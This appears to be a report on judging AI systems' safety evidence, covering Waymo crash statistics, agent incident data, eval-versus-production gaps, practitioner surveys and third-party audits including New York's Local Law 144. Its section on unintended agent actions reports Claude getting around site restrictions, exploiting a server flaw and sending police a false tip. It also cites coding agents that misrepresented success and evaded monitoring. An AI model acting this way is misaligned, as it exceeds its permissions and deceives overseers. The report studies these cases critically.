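The average crash rate would barely reflect the problem even if it included freeways. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, passes 1,000 construction closures and wrongly enters 50 of them, and one of those entries injures somebody. The fleet would otherwise have 6.7 injury crashes at Waymo's rate, compared with 37.7 at the human rate, so the additional crash would lower the reduction from 82% to 80%. A car that wrongly enters one closure in 20 could therefore keep an excellent crash record until it entered one where many people were working.

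Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people face. The argument is convincing for common hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare hazards and for failures that seldom lead to a crash.

The crash record seems solid, though the percentage depends on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because US safety officials estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury figure doesn't use the correction, so the correction can't be the main reason for Waymo's advantage. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but has no data to adjust for the time of day.

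An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The results for individual cities agree less well. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reductions, which can be set beside Waymo's figures for injury crashes:

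| City | Institute's reduction | Waymo's reduction, injury crashes | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 71% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 65% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 35% | 90% | 0.67 | 6.71 |

San Francisco is the best of Waymo's three cities in one analysis and the worst in the other. The analyses cover different numbers of miles and use different human crash rates. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco only because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. A buyer should therefore ask for the crash rates as well as the percentage reduction.

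The record also pools many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the data would weaken the statistics. Both are right, but a robustness grade applies to a particular version, so an average over several years can't show that last month's update was safe.

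The crash record is strong evidence that the cars do better than human drivers on ordinary city streets, in the conditions they have met often. It doesn't show that they are robust to every change within their operational design domain. The freeway incidents count directly against that claim, because under the strict definition a single condition outside the tolerance is enough to fail. On VDE's indicator for shift and outliers, the cars would fit the description for a C (robust only in part of the domain) better than the one for an A.

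The incidents don't establish a failure rate, because the published account omits the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Three entries out of 30 closures would be alarming, but three out of 30,000 might compare well with human drivers. A laboratory shift test could supply the missing number by presenting the cars with a known set of closures.

The regulator had another reason to act without knowing the rate. After similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction, Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the department said that the cars kept entering construction zones. Either the corrections had not lasted or they had not covered enough kinds of closure, so the system fell short on responsiveness to correction as well as robustness.

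The ban might lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but a crash record for surface streets isn't enough to show whether it would. The order requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is much closer to a testable criterion than a general claim of safety.

### Unintended actions by agents

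An agent's mistake on a website can be harder to notice than a car in a construction zone, because it may leave only a line in a log. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, evaded limits on its own web tool, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal effects.

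Errors by deployed models can be detected late. On 18 July, a Claude model that was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

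The spam label limited the harm but did not correct its source, because nobody who saw the label could tell Anthropic that its model was sending false tips. If the benefits office took 81 days to notice an agent's mistake, it would have processed almost 8,900 more claims by then. A supplier's duty to give notice within seven days of identifying a problem would not shorten that delay.

The share of errors that a system's operators correct is the share they detect multiplied by the share of detected errors they fix. If an office detects 30% of an agent's errors and fixes 95% of those, it corrects 28.5% of them. Fixing every detected error would raise this to 30%, while detecting 60% of the errors would raise it to 57%. Laboratory tests of correction start with an error somebody has already found, so a good result shows only that detected errors get fixed.

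Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access works at once, whatever the model has learned, but makes the evaluations less like real use. The training change needs testing on other kinds of restriction, because retraining can have narrow effects.

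### Rates, cases and comparisons

A case report can show that a system is capable of a certain failure and that particular safeguards did not prevent it, but not how common the failure is. Five incidents amount to a rate of 1 in 2,000 if they came from 10,000 sessions, and 1 in 2 million if they came from 10 million. Suppliers also report only the incidents they looked for, found and chose to publish. A supplier that searches its logs carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't, so a buyer who simply counts incidents may penalize the more careful supplier.

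A study that searches a fixed set of sessions can estimate how often agents misbehave. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

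With so many sessions, chance would change the 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. How the sessions were chosen matters more. They came from a public dataset and from the research organisation's own use of agents, and other companies' agents may do different work under different supervision. The rate also excludes any cases the search missed.

Data from real use can show that a laboratory grade is too low or too high. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did. Scores shifted substantially in one direction when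 agents were told the correct objective and in the other when they were told an incorrect one. An agent may therefore score poorly partly because it misunderstood the test, or score well because the test's purpose was too obvious.

Such a comparison is only as good as the match between the two sets of tasks. If real restrictions are easier to recognise than those in the evaluation, the models will seem to behave better in use for that reason alone. The benefits office could get a closer match by taking last month's claims, replacing the names and account numbers, and running them through a test copy of the same version of the tool. If the copy treats the claims differently, and repeated runs rule out chance, the difference must come from the replaced details or the test setting.

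## Surveys of auditors and studies of audits

A buyer that can't compare test results with real use may rely on an auditor instead. How much it should trust the audit depends on what the auditor checks, what the auditor can see, whether another auditor would reach the same conclusion, and who pays for the audit.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues searched for research published between January 2019 and February 2026, kept 74 of 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated their agreement with each requirement on a five-point scale, giving 5,504 ratings. They agreed in 81.2% of the ratings, were neutral in 12.9% and disagreed in 5.9%. The table shows the three requirements with the most support and three of those with the least.

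| Requirement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Audit tools work with the system's existing infrastructure | 88.3% |
| Auditors check the quality of the test data | 87.5% |
| Auditors document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
| The audit includes an independent review | 75.8% |
| The audit covers training methods meant to improve robustness | 73.4% |
| Auditors involve stakeholders according to their exposure to risk | 71.9% |

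Owotogbe and colleagues called a requirement "strongly supported" if at least 75% of respondents agreed and the median rating was at least 4. All but the last two requirements in the table qualified, and those two fell short of 75% by only two and four people. Independent review would also have fallen short if two fewer people had agreed.

The wording may explain the weaker support for training methods. According to the label in the results, an audit "should apply" these methods, which is the developer's job. In the final wording, the auditor only assesses whether they work. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering".

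Two respondents independently pointed out a gap in the requirements, which led to a 44th, on external components. An auditor should identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, and assess how their failure or change could affect it. The auditor should also state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. If the benefits tool ran on another company's language model, for example, an auditor who could not examine that model would have to say so next to any finding that the tool was robust. Nobody rated this requirement, because it came out of the survey.

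The high approval shows that practitioners find little in the list irrelevant or objectionable. It doesn't show that the list improves audits, because Owotogbe and colleagues did not test it in any. Respondents could also agree with every requirement without weighing one against another. About 80% agreed that audits should be cheap, quick and scalable, although most of the other requirements add work. Asking each respondent to divide 100 hours among the requirements would reveal much more about priorities.

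Most respondents were also not experienced auditors. Only 42 of the 128 had taken part in auditing or assessing robustness, 40% had less than a year of such experience, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses, so people who already cared about audits may be overrepresented.

The written comments are more useful than the ratings. Owotogbe and colleagues treated 394 of the 586 usable comments as reasons to refine a requirement and 162 as reasons to keep one. For instance, respondents wanted auditors to state what was out of scope and to do less work on low-risk systems.

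### A trial of third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried their method on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean an assessment of both how an organisation built a system and the results, with the aim of helping the organisation improve.

The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people it affects. The assessor then interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. A grading matrix covers each stage from the original idea to monitoring in use, with separate grades for process and outcome: lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades:

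- The assessor did not have enough access to judge the system.
- Access was adequate, but the system falls below baseline expectations.
- The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The grade for inadequate access is a useful addition to the rating schemes' letter scales. It prevents assessors from giving a middling grade when evidence is missing, and it shows buyers that the supplier withheld something the assessor needed.

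One trial concerned a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it. One said that the business had pushed for the tool in order to show that it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The other trial concerned a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user, wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

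Interviews found these serious problems, which an accuracy test would miss. But Kim and colleagues collected no data on model performance or other outcomes, so the trials don't show whether the method can detect poor robustness or calibration. Members of the research team carried out both trials, and they had used interviews from the first to design the matrix. Nobody checked whether the organisations later improved.

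Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the method. They generally found it clear, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Interviews depend on questions that people can answer. One housing worker doubted they had been of any help because the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking. An assessor of the benefits tool might learn more by asking a caseworker what happened after they last reversed a ruling.

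### How much access buys how much confidence

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues for auditing developers of the most capable models sets out what an auditor needs at each of its four assurance levels. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
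|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, incident records, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
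| 3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any process or decision | Years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques unknown to the auditors |

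Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

A typical level 1 conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion covers only that system in the configuration tested. Brundage and colleagues warn against applying it to everything the company runs. A company may have riskier internal models, or may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. At level 2, the auditor checks that the audited model is the one customers actually use.

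The benefits office could not afford even the cheapest of these audits, but it could use one the developer had paid for. It would still need its own test of the finished tool, because an audit of the underlying model doesn't cover the software that reads payslips or sends rulings to the payment system.

### An audit law in force

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law's record shows what can happen when audits become compulsory, though it doesn't cover robustness, calibration or correction.

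For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers in the same study with open jobs in the city, 14 had published audits and 12 had published notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. In both groups, about 5% had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided its tool was exempt or used no such tool. A public list of the tools each employer uses, with its reasons for claiming an exemption, would let outsiders distinguish these cases.

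BABL AI's published *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) does not determine whether the law applies to the model it audited. The audited company is responsible for ensuring that the bias testing meets the audit's criteria and that its documents contain no misrepresentations. This resembles the reliance on company statements at level 1.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also points out that the law requires companies to publish audit results but not to stop using a biased tool. The institute found only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit, and concluded that the law had failed to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. By early November 2024, however, at least 116 audits were public, so any count depends on how widely someone searches.

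DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective in December 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to complain, 75% were misrouted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the city has promised changes. DCI sells the audits that the law requires, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

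### Whether two auditors would agree

The Comptroller's review also provides a rare comparison of two assessments of the same companies. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's enforcement agency had found one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones. Some companies may have had several problems, so these figures don't give a rate of agreement. Both teams were judging employers' compliance with a law, not grading an AI system. Still, the size of the gap suggests that whether an assessment finds problems can depend heavily on who does it and how thoroughly.

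Two auditors can also disagree without either making a mistake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the New York rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 45% of women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.90, above the usual warning level of 0.80. Recruiters then interview 60% of the recommended men and 50% of the recommended women, so 30% of all men and 22.5% of all women get an interview. The ratio for the whole process is 0.75, below the warning level. An auditor of the benefits tool faces the same choice between testing the tool's rulings and testing the decisions tenants receive after caseworkers review those rulings.

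Owotogbe and colleagues leave open whether their requirements would help auditors reach consistent conclusions. They suggest having several auditors assess the same system, then comparing each audit's scope, evidence, tests and conclusions. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought errors could arise from causes such as differences in assessors' skill and judgement.

Such a study should correct for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

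κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Owotogbe and colleagues used it when two researchers independently decided which of 606 full papers to keep. The two agreed on 94.2% of the papers, but they rejected most of them, so chance alone would have produced about 77.7% agreement. Kappa was therefore 0.74.

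Correcting for chance agreement could matter more for letter grades. Suppose two assessors each give a B to 80% of products, an A to 10% and a C to 10%. They would agree on 66% of products by chance, so if they actually agreed on 75%, kappa would be only 0.26. A buyer could learn little from such grades about which products were better, even though 75% agreement sounds reliable.

### Who pays the auditor

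Disagreement between auditors is more dangerous when the supplier can choose among them. If each auditor has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly passing a product that should fail, a supplier that quietly hires three and publishes the best result has a 49% chance of a pass.

An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in more work. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

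Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent research on having someone other than the audited company pay for audits. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, though mainly about failures that lead to claims. A tenant who never appeals a wrongful refusal may cost an insurer nothing. A regulator could instead collect a levy from companies and assign auditors itself, so suppliers would no longer choose their own. Business customers could also pay, but a small office could hardly force a large developer to open its records. The researchers don't endorse any of these arrangements because there is little evidence about how well they work. Some of the researchers work for organisations that assess models, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they also have an interest in how this market develops.

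Auditors' independence is hard to protect while developers can choose whether to be assessed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. Developers also have substantial influence over the terms of an audit, so an auditor that wants access to the next model may soften its findings about the current one. The field has no generally accepted criteria for these audits, which makes it harder to tell when an auditor has been lenient.

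The small number of clients makes independence harder still. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor whose income came equally from six developers would get about 17% from each. It could stay below the limit by taking other clients or by working as one member of a larger group of auditors.

### How soon a result goes stale

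Under New York's law, an audit is valid for a year. If a supplier updates its tool every month, an employer near the end of that year could be relying on an audit done 11 updates ago.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire automatically, which would require each finding to list the conditions it depends on.

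There is no consensus yet on which changes are material. In the survey, 84% agreed that auditors should reassess robustness repeatedly or after relevant changes, but one respondent cautioned against a new assessment after every minor change. An auditor can reduce the burden of reassessment by attaching conditions to individual findings instead of the whole report. If the supplier of the benefits tool replaced the tool's language model, the finding on photographed payslips would lapse. The finding that reversals reach the payment system could stand if the connection to that system had not changed.

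Suppliers don't always announce changes, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use automated checks more. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", a pattern in its outputs. This could reveal that a supplier had replaced the model, but not that its inputs had changed, for example because claimants had started sending photographs.
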